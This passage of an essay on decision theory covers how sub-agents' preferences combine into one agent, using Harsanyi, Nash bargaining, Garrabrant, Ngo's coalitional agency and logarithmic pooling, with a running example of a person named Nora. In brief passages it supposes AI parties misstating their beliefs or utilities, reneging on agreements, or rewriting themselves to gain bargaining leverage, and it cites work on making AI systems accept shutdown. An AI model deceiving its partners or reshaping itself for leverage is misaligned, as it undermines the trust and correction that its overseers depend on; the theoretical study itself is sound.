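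The independence axiom, which Allais's example challenged, rules out preferring the coin toss. The axiom applies to ties as well as preferences. Since "Alice gets it" and "Bob gets it" are equally good, they must remain equally good when each is mixed half and half with "Bob gets it". Mixing turns "Alice gets it" into the coin toss and leaves "Bob gets it" unchanged, so the toss must be exactly as good as giving the cake to Bob. Anyone who thinks the toss is better has to reject independence for the pair, even if Alice and Bob each obey it. The Pareto condition doesn't apply here, because Alice and Bob disagree about whether the toss is better than giving the cake to Bob.

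Defenders of the axiom can reply that Diamond has described the outcomes in too little detail. Bob getting the cake after a fair toss is a different outcome from Bob getting it through favouritism. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, build a theory along these lines, in which how well off people end up can depend on the chances they had beforehand. This works, but if every feature of a procedure can count as part of the outcome, we can explain away almost any violation of independence.

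Giving up the axiom also has a drawback. An agent that prefers tossing a coin to giving Bob the cake has a reason to toss again whenever Bob wins. To stop, it has to treat the first toss as binding. Scott Garrabrant, who rejects independence, thinks that rational agents should be able to lock in fairness in this way, through earlier agreements.

Fair chances among Nora's parts matter mainly for practical reasons. A need that always loses can still affect what she does, as when she goes without sleep and may then fall asleep at her desk.

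### The case for weights after all

Ngo's critics have a strong reply to the cake example, which is that any efficient agreement between Alice and Bob maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities. An agreement is efficient if they can't improve it for one of them without making it worse for the other. Picture every possible agreement as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility along the bottom and Bob's up the side. They can choose between any two agreements by tossing a biased coin, so every point on the straight line between two available points is also available. The available region therefore has no dents. An efficient agreement lies on the region's outer edge, and through any point on the edge of a region without dents, one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, and no available agreement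 has a higher weighted sum than the efficient one.

So every efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum. Critch (2017) proves this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for policies, which are complete plans for what a machine will do after anything it might observe. If Alice and Bob settle on an agreement that does not maximise any weighted sum, another agreement would be better for at least one of them and no worse for the other.

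When the edge is curved, the weights usually single out one agreement. In the cake example the edge is a straight line, so with equal weights every division ties, and Alice and Bob have to bargain over which point to choose. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, for instance, picks the midpoint. They can reach it by tossing a coin and building an agent that serves only the winner. If their utilities are linear, neither has reason to object, because each values an even chance of a whole cake exactly as much as half a cake for certain. Readers who find the gamble unattractive are probably imagining someone who values the first slice more than later ones.

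An agent that doesn't care who gets the cake can do better than one that always shares. Suppose a day's money buys ten cakes for one of them but only eight for the other, and they have no idea beforehand which of them will be cheaper to supply. If they split the money evenly, each can expect 4.5 cakes. If all the money goes to whoever is cheaper to supply, each can expect 5.

Ngo accepts the mathematics but answers that real parties couldn't reach such agreements or keep to them. First, they have reasons to lie. If all the money goes to whoever is cheaper to supply, Alice will want to look cheap. She can also gain by misreporting what she wants. Suppose she and Bob both have square-root utilities and equal weights, so each gets half the cake if both are honest. If Alice claims her utility is linear, the agent will maximise *x* + √(1 − *x*), and she gets three quarters. If Bob tells the same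 lie, every division again gives the same total reported utility.

Another problem is that the loser of the coin toss gets nothing more from the deal and so has every reason to break it. Some of Ngo's critics suggest that AI systems could solve this by building a successor together, checking its code, and handing over all their resources to it. Ngo replies that this only helps when the successor's code states its goals explicitly. If the parties are neural networks that nobody can interpret, neither can tell what the other's goals are or what the successor's will be. Even with explicit goals, a party could rewrite itself before the merger to get better terms, for example by making itself furious when it gets no cake.

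Outsiders can also skew the division of cake. A friend of Alice's might offer the merged agent a tiny discount on any cake that Alice eats. Since the agent doesn't otherwise care who eats the cake, Alice would get all of it.

This last problem is the least serious, because it depends on an exact tie, and ties are rare when utilities curve. Lying and reneging are problems whatever the shape of the utilities. But they are objections to a way of reaching agreement, while the critics' argument is only about what an efficient agreement looks like, so both can be right. A weighted sum may sometimes describe Nora's choices quite well, but it can't fully explain how her parts came to act together, because they never agreed to a contract and the part that lost last night hasn't gone away.

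### Different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In Leonard Savage's theory of 1954, which applies expected utility to cases where nobody knows the odds, each agent has probabilities of its own. Suppose that Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and Bob thinks it is 0.2. If we simply add up their expected utilities with equal weights, an outcome that happens in the rain contributes

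0.5 × 0.8 × *u*(Alice) + 0.5 × 0.2 × *u*(Bob) = 0.4*u*(Alice) + 0.1*u*(Bob)

where *u*(Alice) and *u*(Bob) are their utilities for that outcome. The same outcome on a dry day contributes 0.1*u*(Alice) + 0.4*u*(Bob). So the merged agent cares four times as much about Alice as about Bob if it rains, and four times as much about Bob as about Alice if it doesn't. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can't be like this. It may think that rain is likely or unlikely, which would scale both of its numbers up or down together, but wet weather doesn't change whose cake matters more to it.

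Mongin (1995) formalized this conflict as an impossibility theorem in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. Suppose that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms. Under a weak Pareto condition and some technical restrictions, one member must be a dictator. Under a strong Pareto condition, no solution exists. The restrictions exclude cases in which one member's utilities or beliefs are a simple combination of the others'. Without them, other solutions sometimes exist.

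Replacing expected utility with a looser theory of choice doesn't help much. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, finds that for a broad class of such theories, consistent aggregation is still impossible unless everyone maximises expected utility and has the same beliefs.

The problem may be the Pareto condition. Suppose a publisher offers Nora a second book. Her working part wants a demanding book and is 80 per cent sure that this one will be demanding. Her resting part wants an easy book and is 80 per cent sure that this one will be easy. If each part gains 1 from the kind of book it wants and loses 1 from the other kind, each expects a gain of 0.6, so both want her to accept. But if both used the true chance of a demanding book, whatever it is, one part's expected gain would equal the other's expected loss. They agree only because they differ both about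 what the book will be like and about which kind of book is good. Mongin later called this spurious unanimity, and *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) describes it as his diagnosis of why Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ.

Nora seems to have little reason to defer to a consensus like this. She could instead follow her parts' agreement only about outcomes once the facts are known, and use her own probabilities before then. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that one can respect unanimity both before and after the facts are known when everyone assigns the same probabilities, but not in general when beliefs differ. If Nora respected it only afterwards, or only for gambles whose probabilities her parts agree on, she could go back to adding up utilities. She would then need a separate rule for combining beliefs, such as logarithmic pooling, and would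 sometimes have to refuse a deal that every part of her wants.

### Betting with influence

Critch instead keeps the Pareto condition and gives up the assumption that the merged agent has one forecast and one fixed set of priorities. His two players, who could be people, companies or states, choose a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. An efficient policy must evaluate each player's utility using that player's own beliefs. It must also change the weight on each player's utility as the machine makes observations. At any time, that weight is proportional to the player's original weight multiplied by the probability the player assigned to everything the machine has observed so far.

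Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.2. If it rains, we multiply each weight by that person's forecast, which leaves 0.4 and 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling them to sum to one. If it had stayed dry, Bob's weight would have been 0.8. If both make the same forecasts for the next day and it rains again, Alice's weight is about 0.94 and Bob's about 0.06.

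The arithmetic is the same as for updating a belief on evidence, but here it changes whose interests count. Critch suggests that if people work in a similar way, the shift might feel from the inside like finding the answer to a moral question. He offers this as an interpretation and has no evidence that people work this way.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use a bet to explain why a good forecaster should get more cake. In their example, each person values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If a robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each of them expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, compared with 20 from sharing. No fixed weights can achieve this. Alice always gets the cake if her weight is above two thirds, Bob always gets it if her weight is below one third,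 and they share it if her weight is in between. At the two boundaries, two of these outcomes tie, but no way of breaking the ties gives both people 27. Under Critch's rule, they start with equal weights, and seeing a red cake raises Alice's to 0.9, so she gets the whole cake. If they had started with the same beliefs, the weights would never have changed, and Harsanyi's formula would have been right.

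But this is also a case of spurious unanimity. A bystander who thinks red and green are equally likely would expect each of them to get only 15 from the bet. No single probability of red would make both expect more from the bet than from sharing. Critch's result shows what the parties would agree to in advance given their own beliefs, not that the agreement is good for them. It also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen a weather report that Alice hasn't, she should learn from his forecast before betting against it. Nora's parts share one memory, so lasting disagreements of this kind may be rarer among them than among people, though hope and fatigue can still make the same deadline look different.

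Critch's rule complicates the contrast between aggregation and joint value formation. Two merged agents could start with identical parts and an identical agreement, yet have very different priorities after one has a wet month and the other a dry one. Their histories have changed their values, but each part still wants what it did at the start, and a fixed formula describes the whole change. So if two Noras start out the same and develop different priorities, that alone isn't evidence that Nora's parts have reshaped one another. The evidence would have to show that the parts themselves want different things than they did before.

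Ngo counts Critch's result in favour of coalitional agency, because parts that stake their influence on forecasts resemble traders in a prediction market. The support is limited, because Critch lists honest reporting among the problems he has not solved. Players might misstate their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal, and Ngo makes the same complaint about weighted sums. Players might also renege, and Critch and Russell recognise that the benefits depend on both sides upholding the contract after the bets are settled. If Bob had been certain of a dry day, for example, a single shower would have cut his weight to zero, and no later success could restore it. He would then have no reason to stay in the agreement unless something outside it kept him there.

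## Bargaining, and whether a coalition stays a coalition

Bob might leave Critch's contract because its weights ignore what he could get by walking away. Bargaining theory begins with exactly that. In 1950 John Nash described a bargain by the expected utilities two parties could reach together and by what each would get if they failed to agree, which economists call the disagreement point. If failure would give them *d*₁ and *d*₂, Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

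(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

An agreement is eligible only if it leaves neither party worse off than they would be if bargaining failed. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a guide to Scott Garrabrant's work on bargaining, explains that without this restriction the formula could pick a deal that harms both sides, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

Suppose again that Nora's working and resting parts each value their own favourite at 10, the extra hour at 8 and the other's favourite at 0. If they can't agree, she sits at her desk until one, too tired to translate and too worried to sleep, an outcome worth 2 to each part. The extra hour gives each part a gain of 6, so the product of the gains is 36. A coin toss between finishing and bed gives each an expected 5, a gain of 3, and the product is only 9, so Nash's solution is the extra hour.

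The parts don't need a common scale, because multiplying the working part's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten, and the same option wins. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that gives the same answer after such changes of scale, leaves no available gain unused, treats parties in identical positions identically, and gives the same answer when an agreement the parties wouldn't have chosen becomes unavailable.

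But the outcome now depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose that when the parts can't agree, the working part usually keeps Nora at her desk anyway, so failing to agree is worth 9 to the working part and 0 to the resting part. The solution becomes a lottery with a three-in-four chance of finishing and a one-in-four chance of the extra hour, even though neither part's preferences have changed. So if Nora's values come from a Nash bargain, they partly reflect which of her parts can do without the other. This is still an aggregation rule, but it takes into account the parts' power as well as their preferences.

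With three parts, it is harder to say what happens if bargaining fails, because the other two may still make a deal if the careful part leaves. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* avoids this difficulty by assuming that each part acts alone unless all of them agree.

### Geometric rationality

Most people who combine utilities add them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes the sum as the most commonly accepted method across the behavioural sciences, philosophy and AI development, and contrasts it with the Nash product, which represents a "contractualist" approach based on agreement. Garrabrant builds a whole theory of choice on the product. He calls it geometric rationality, because the whole ranks gambles by a weighted geometric mean of the parts' expected utilities:

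(EU₁)^*w*₁ × (EU₂)^*w*₂ × …

The weights sum to one, and each part's utility counts upwards from a zero point, such as what it would get without a deal.

If any part gets nothing, the product is zero, so the rule won't choose an option that leaves a part with nothing as long as another option gives every part something. With equal weights, doubling one part's utility makes up for halving another's, so a small gain to a part that has very little can offset a larger loss to a part that has more. When Alice and Bob have linear utilities, the rule divides their cake in proportion to their weights. If the cake can't be cut, the rule ranks Diamond's coin toss above giving the cake to either person outright, which scores zero, because a fair toss gives each an expected half and scores more than zero.

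In *Respecting your Local Preferences*, Garrabrant applies the idea to one person. Two thirds of this person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. If the larger part won outright, the person would never play. In his example, the person could be in any of five situations, where effort is one, two, three, four or five times as likely to succeed. Under the geometric rule, the best plan is to play games in the two situations where effort achieves least and work full time in the other three. If the parts bargained afresh in each situation, the person would work two thirds of the time in all of them. Both parts do better by agreeing on the plan before they know which situation they are in. Over the five situations, the world-saving part gets a total of 12 instead of 10, and the game-playing part gets 2 instead of about 1.7.

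That is also why Garrabrant gives up the independence axiom. His main example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob prefers Boston strongly enough that they would choose it if those were the only options. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of getting a job in California. He would love living there, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston, so they will move there if he gets the job. Garrabrant thinks they should otherwise move to Atlanta, because the high chance of moving to California already benefits Bob so much.

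Suppose, for example, that Alice values Atlanta at 4 and the other two cities at 2, while Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 3 and California at 10. With equal weights, we can compare the products of their values. Without California, Boston beats Atlanta by 6 to 4. An 80 per cent chance of California and a 20 per cent chance of Atlanta gives Alice an expected value of 2.4 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 19.7. Replacing Atlanta with Boston gives them 2 and 8.6, for a product of 17.2. Adding the same chance of California to both options therefore reverses the couple's preference.

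This seems to allow a money pump, because a couple who reconsidered after the job fell through would pay to switch to Boston. Garrabrant's couple refuse to switch because they stick to the plan they made when California was still possible, and they are safe from exploitation only as long as they keep to it.

One reply is that "Atlanta after losing the job" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", so independence still holds, as in the reply to Diamond. Another is that Bob could take Boston and compensate Alice. Garrabrant stipulates that adequate compensation isn't possible here, but *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* warns that ignoring such payments can make a wasteful deal look efficient. In its example, the Nash solution splits some tokens between Alice and Bob, although both would do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid her. Similarly, Nora's resting part might give up tonight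 in exchange for a free Sunday, if something guaranteed the Sunday.

Other critics say it is a mistake to call the couple's decision-making procedure a preference. Garrabrant responds by asking why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't, since Bob also has conflicting desires.

For any one convex set of options (one without dents), the geometric choice, which maximises a product, also maximises some weighted sum, by the argument from the previous section. Each part's weight in that sum is its *w* divided by its expected utility, so a part that is doing badly counts for more. These weights shift whenever the options or the odds change, whereas an expected-utility maximiser keeps its weights fixed.

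### Bargaining over how to decide

Ngo names Garrabrant's work as a significant influence on coalitional agency. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo treats an agent's goals as sub-agents that look after their own interests and understand their situation. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic. Bargaining between that goal and the others shapes how the others develop, and outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining power. A simple goal can keep its influence in a much cleverer agent because it secured a place early, as Ngo thinks his own childhood goals did.

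His account has to let goals develop because the concepts behind them can fail. A medieval believer whose first priority is getting into heaven may later conclude that heaven doesn't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive, but a rule that takes fixed preferences as inputs cannot choose between these options.

In 2025 Ngo took a more formal approach and asked what a group of expected-utility maximisers would build if they formed a coalition. An agreement about outcomes would have to cover every situation the coalition might face, and nobody can list them all. The parties could bargain over a procedure instead. Nora's parts could agree that the working part decides on weeknights and the resting part at weekends, without knowing what deadlines or invitations will come.

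Ngo wants the procedure to be incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following it honestly. His simplest examples are giving each sub-agent one type of decision, picking a sub-agent at random for each decision, voting between two options, and letting one sub-agent choose another to delegate to. A theorem Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 explains why such lists are short. When voters can rank three or more options in any order, a voting rule that never rewards a dishonest ballot must be a lottery over rules that each either respond to only one voter or have only two possible winners. A more complex procedure needs payments between the parties or some restriction on what they can want.

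Ngo's best-known example, dividing a cake by "I cut, you choose", is less secure than he suggests. Suppose the working part divides the week's seven evenings into two lots and the resting part chooses one. If the working part values all evenings equally and knows nothing about the resting part, it does best to make the lots as even as it can. But if it knows that the resting part wants Friday more than the other six evenings together, it can offer Friday as one lot and keep the other six. The procedure guarantees each side about half by its own estimate, but a cutter who knows the chooser well can still gain by dividing dishonestly, and parts that share a brain probably do know each other well.

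Ngo compares four forms that a composite agent could take.

| Form | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A full policy, covering every situation | Leaves no gain unused | No help with new problems |
| An expected-utility maximiser | Obeys the axioms | Inflexible, and the theory doesn't explain how to build it |
| A decision procedure | Flexible, and the parts can actually set it up | Breaks down when parts act strategically, and is hard to reason about |
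| An incentive-compatible procedure | Flexible, possible to set up, and stable when parts act strategically | Hard to design or reason about |

Ngo acknowledges a further problem with the last form. A procedure turns the parts' inputs into decisions but has no beliefs or goals of its own. If Nora were only a rota of weeknights and weekends, we could predict what she would do, but it would be odd to say she wanted anything.

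### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo instead derives beliefs and goals from active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. A goal is a prediction so rigid that acting is easier than revising it. Ngo defines a sub-agent within such a system as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. A cluster can be as small as someone's attitudes to a single object or as large as an ideology, depending on how much consistency we require.

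When clusters disagree, the standard approach averages their predictions and gives more weight to the confident ones. A cluster can then gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo proposes three replacements:

- A prediction market for beliefs. Sub-agents buy and sell shares in claims about the world, and lose money when they are wrong.
- An auction for actions. A plan usually needs control of many steps at once, so sub-agents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan and collect the reward. One that overstates its plan's value pays more than it gets back.
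- A vote for values. No later observation settles which values are correct, so there is nothing for a market to pay out on. Ngo favours the random ballot from the moral parliament, though he concedes that it invites threats.

The "coalitional agency hypothesis" is that the two routes lead to much the same result. Ngo suspects that expected-utility maximisers who bargained ideally over procedures would often settle on something like this combination. We could then call the market's prices the agent's beliefs and the result of the vote its goals.

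The case for agreeing on procedures has some support, since people who can't foresee their disputes do write constitutions, but the convergence is a conjecture. Critch's theorem about shifting weights supports the part about betting, if we accept Ngo's reading of it, but nobody has derived the auction or the vote from bargaining. The auction also brings back an old difficulty, because bidders need a common currency and someone has to decide how much each part starts with and how its rewards convert into that currency.

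### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that a group of sub-agents can behave sensibly without a utility function. His example is an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza and likes pepperoni and mushroom together best. Between pepperoni alone and mushroom alone, it keeps whichever it has. Its preferences are incomplete, which differs from indifference because an indifferent agent would swap whenever swapping was free.

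A committee of two would behave the same way if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushrooms, and either could veto a change. Nobody could pump money out of this committee, because every swap it accepts helps at least one member and harms neither, so no series of swaps can bring it back to where it started with less money. If Nora's two parts both had vetoes, she would stay where she already was, whether at her desk or in bed.

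Conversely, given a finite number of options and preferences without cycles, we can always find a committee that would produce those preferences by unanimous agreement, though it may need many members. As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an observer could describe the agent this way whatever is inside it. Wentworth conjectures that evolution would tend to produce real committees, because small changes to a committee leave another committee, which still avoids cycles, while small changes to most other designs would introduce them.

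Wentworth's favourite real case is a market. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reconstructs a conversation between the two of them. The dialogue describes a market for peppers and mushrooms with two traders, Alice, who cares more about peppers, and Bob, who cares more about mushrooms. The market accepts an offer of 25,000 peppers for 10,000 of its mushrooms if Alice owns nearly everything and refuses if Bob does, although prices are the same in both cases. Its choices therefore depend on how wealth is distributed, which can't be inferred from the prices.

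### The argument for collapse

Soares thought that competent traders would bargain rather than veto every offer that hurts one of them. Suppose the market can accept either or both of two offers. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Each offer hurts someone, so a committee with vetoes refuses both. But Alice and Bob could accept both and have Alice give Bob one pepper, which leaves each of them a pepper better off. Soares added that they need a shared sense of fairness to agree on that split, because their utility functions alone don't determine it.

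Wentworth was persuaded, and developed the argument with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities for the possible toppings:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They could sign a contract to give up these two vetoes.

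The contract benefits both David and John if, for example, they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy and will get one offer, which is anchovy if they hold mushroom and pepperoni if they hold anchovy. With vetoes, they keep the topping they started with, so David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. With the contract, they are equally likely to end up with anchovy or pepperoni, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

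If they start with anchovy three times out of four, the same contract lowers David's expectation from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having them draw lots when signing. If John gives up his veto for certain and David gives his up with a probability of one third, the chance of anchovy stays at three quarters, and the remaining quarter changes from mushroom to pepperoni. David's expectation then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

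Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever a group prefers one option to another but can't compare either with some third option. If no such trio exists, the options fall into tiers, the group prefers anything in a higher tier to anything in a lower one, and numbering the tiers gives a utility function. So a group of parts that can make contracts should keep making them until it acts like a single utility maximiser. They present this as an intuitive argument and expect others to make it rigorous. The gaps they list include that the parts may disagree about which offers are coming, and that the parts, oddly, plan ahead when they sign contracts but not when they trade.

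### Does the committee have to merge?

In the discussion that followed *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the pair get stuck only because they judge each swap separately. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, they reject a series of trades if another available series ends in an outcome that neither likes less and at least one likes more. If they know that accepting anchovy now will bring an offer of pepperoni later, they won't stay with mushroom. They may end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and they still have no preference between those two.

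Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know what offers are coming. Thornley then extended the rule to uncertain offers by having the agent compare the lotteries its plans would produce. An agent that follows the rule could reliably take pepperoni over mushroom but choose at random between anchovy and either of them, and no utility function over toppings fits that pattern. So incomplete preferences needn't leave an agent worse off in any way it could have foreseen. But Thornley admits that such an agent would have no reason to resist having its preferences completed. This matters to him because, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that people can shut them down.

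Contracts also have costs. Another participant in the discussion cited a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. When it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can secure every sale that would, unless an outsider subsidises it. Rational parties can therefore miss out on gains even when contracts are free to write. A third objection involved two castaways and a rescue boat with room for one. They would do better to draw lots than to fight, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result.

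This suggests that collapse depends on what the parts can do. At the end of Soares's dialogue, Wentworth remarks that no argument will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start making side deals. Soares accepts this, and claims only that very capable systems won't pass up certain gains. Nora's parts probably lie somewhere between organs and traders. If they have merged, what she does at eleven o'clock shouldn't depend on whether she is already in bed, though for most people it surely does.

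Ngo's coalition also needs binding agreements, and nothing outside the agent enforces them. In *Coalitional agency*, he suggests that self-trust could hold them in place. Someone who breaks an earlier self's commitments has little reason to expect a later self to keep their own, so many agents might settle on keeping commitments. He admits that this is speculative, and the arrangement is essentially a bargain between a person's successive selves.

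A critic who debated coalitional agency with Ngo denies that agents need sub-agents. A basic chess engine has none, for example, and just searches possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula. Where sub-agents do exist, the critic argues, evolution or training keeps them only because they help the whole form accurate beliefs and pursue its goals, so further improvement should turn them into "gears". The Portuguese man o' war, for instance, is a colony of small organisms with separate jobs, but it hunts and drifts so much like a single animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. The critic also argues that a coalition based on Nash bargaining is unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random, which would turn the coalition into an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

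Ngo replies that picking a random leader would waste most of what the parts could gain. Coalitions sometimes collapse, as when countries fall into dictatorship, but he thinks these countries tend to lose out to ones that avoid it. He calls this metastability, meaning that a coalition can fail but has an advantage while it lasts. Another participant doubts the historical evidence, because democracies have been prominent only since the eighteenth century, and adds that advanced AI may end their advantage.

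Ngo is right about the random leader in Nora's case. A random leader would give each part an expected 5, while the extra hour gives each 8. But a maximiser that weighted both parts equally would also choose the extra hour, so his reply doesn't show that a coalition is better than a well-designed merger.

Ngo's better argument is that merging the different parts of an agent into one set of concepts risks losing useful warnings, much as merging two political factions tends to lose something that one of them cared about. One part may come up with a clever, convoluted plan that another part can't fault in the plan's own terms but still recognises as the sort that fails. Ngo accepts that such a warning would be worthless to an agent that could calculate everything, as the program Stockfish nearly can in chess, and that coalitions and ideal maximisers would then behave alike. But he thinks that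 even AI systems far more capable than people would fall well short of that when planning in the real world. The critic sees no reason why an agent couldn't keep several incompatible models of the world without letting them compete for control.

Evidence from existing AI systems does little to settle this. The critic says that the best learning systems aren't coalitions of smaller agents, and that "mixture of experts" models, which send each input to a few specialised components, don't seem worthwhile. Many leading language models now use that design, but their "experts" are blocks of parameters with no evident aims, so their success doesn't support Ngo's view either. Ngo agrees that coalitional agency needs much more mathematics before it counts as a theory, starting with what sub-agents would converge on if they bargained over the structure of their own coalition.

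## Merging sub-agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) provide some of that mathematics in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They ask when each sub-agent does better inside the whole than alone, without addressing bargaining. They describe each sub-agent, and the whole, as a probability distribution over outcomes.

Nora's working part might give finishing a probability of 0.299, the extra hour 0.7 and bed 0.001. These numbers are a forecast and a goal at once, because the part acts so as to bring the outcomes about with those probabilities. Its utility for an outcome *o* is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome:

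*U*(*o*) = log *P*(*o*)

An outcome that is certain has a utility of 0. Less likely outcomes have negative utilities, which fall without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the working part's utilities are −0.357 for the extra hour, −1.207 for finishing and −6.908 for bed.

The definition fits language models most naturally. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then drawing one. Its initial training raises the logarithm of the probability it gives to real text. Lee and colleagues treat the tokens a model is likely to choose as the ones it prefers.

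### Predictions as preferences

The assumption that predictions can be treated as preferences comes from active inference, which Ngo's account of coalitions also uses. In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit, an AI researcher, traces the field to Karl Friston and others. He calls it very ambitious because its proponents claim to have a general theory of agency in living systems.

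In active inference, a system's model includes a probability distribution over observations that gives high probability to those the system seeks or needs. A mammal's distribution might centre on a body temperature of 37 degrees. The system chooses actions that keep two quantities low, which *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) calls risk and ambiguity. Risk is the distance between an action's likely outcomes and the outcomes the system prefers. Ambiguity is high when observations would reveal little about the state of the world. A cold mammal therefore has reason to find shelter, which reduces risk, and to look around first, which reduces ambiguity.

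Active inference normally separates a system's preferences from its predictions about what its actions will lead to. Lee and colleagues use one distribution for both, which is a stronger assumption, because an outcome can be expected without being wanted. A weather forecaster who is 90 per cent sure of rain may be dreading it, and Nora's resting part may be nearly certain that she will finish only because she always does. A language model that gives a high probability to a sad ending may only have learned that such stories usually end sadly.

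Active inference doesn't guarantee that several agents will act as one, either. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) simulated active inference agents playing games with one another and found that the group as a whole did not necessarily minimise expected free energy, the quantity that combines risk and ambiguity. A theory of composite agents therefore needs a separate account of how the parts combine.

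### Two ways to pool

Lee and colleagues compare two standard rules for merging distributions. In both, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

*P*(*o*) = *w*₁*P*₁(*o*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*) + …

Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, each raised to its weight, and divides by a constant *Z* so that the results sum to one:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*w*₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^*w*₂ × … / *Z*

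Linear pooling is equivalent to picking a part at random and letting it decide, like the random ballot in the moral parliament. Under logarithmic pooling, any part that finds an outcome very improbable pulls down its combined probability, and a part that gives it zero probability vetoes it.

Suppose the resting part is the mirror image of the working part, and the two have equal weights. (The figures for Nora's parts are illustrations calculated for the purpose, and don't come from Lee and colleagues.)

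| | Finish | Extra hour | Bed | Expected log score for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working part alone | 0.299 | 0.7 | 0.001 | −0.618 |
| Resting part alone | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.299 | −0.618 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.024 | 0.953 | 0.024 | −0.531 |
| Linear pool | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.15 | −1.467 |

The last column gives a part's average utility, using its own logarithms and the probabilities in that row. For the working part in the logarithmic pool, this is

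0.0235 × (−1.207) + 0.953 × (−0.357) + 0.0235 × (−6.908) = −0.531

Both parts gain from the logarithmic pool. The working part loses most of its chance of finishing, but the extra hour, which it prefers, becomes much more likely, and this outweighs a small rise in the chance of bed. Under linear pooling, the chance of bed rises to 15 per cent, and both parts lose heavily.

This may look like an alternative to adding up utilities, but taking logarithms of the second formula gives

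log *P*(*o*) = *w*₁ log *P*₁(*o*) + *w*₂ log *P*₂(*o*) + … − log *Z*

Since utilities here are the logarithms of probabilities, the whole's utility for each outcome is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, minus a constant, which is the form Harsanyi derived. Logarithmic pooling therefore still adds up utilities, even though it differs from averaging beliefs. The main difference is that Harsanyi's society chooses the option with the highest total, whereas a pooled agent chooses at random, with higher totals making an option more likely to be chosen.

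The rule also imposes a common scale on the parts, because each part's probabilities must sum to one. The lower the probability a part assigns to an outcome, the more influence it then has over that outcome, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. If the resting part claims that its probability of finishing is one in a million, and adds the difference to its probability of going to bed, the pooled probability of finishing drops from 2.4 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The resting part's expected score, measured by its true utilities, rises from −0.531 to −0.382. So logarithmic pooling isn't the incentive-compatible procedure that Ngo wants for a coalition.

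### When every part gains

Lee and colleagues define a part's welfare gap as its expected log score under the pool minus its expected log score alone. If *P* is the pool and *Pᵢ* is the part, the gap is

Δ*ᵢ* = *H*(*Pᵢ*) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *Pᵢ*)

Here *H* is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and equals zero when one outcome is certain. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pool departs from the part. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two are identical. So a part gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than the part's by more than the divergence. In Nora's logarithmic pool, entropy falls by 0.395 and the divergence is 0.308, so each part gains 0.087.

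With only two outcomes, a pool can never benefit one part without harming another. If a part gives the first outcome a probability of *xᵢ* and the pool gives it *x*, the gap simplifies to

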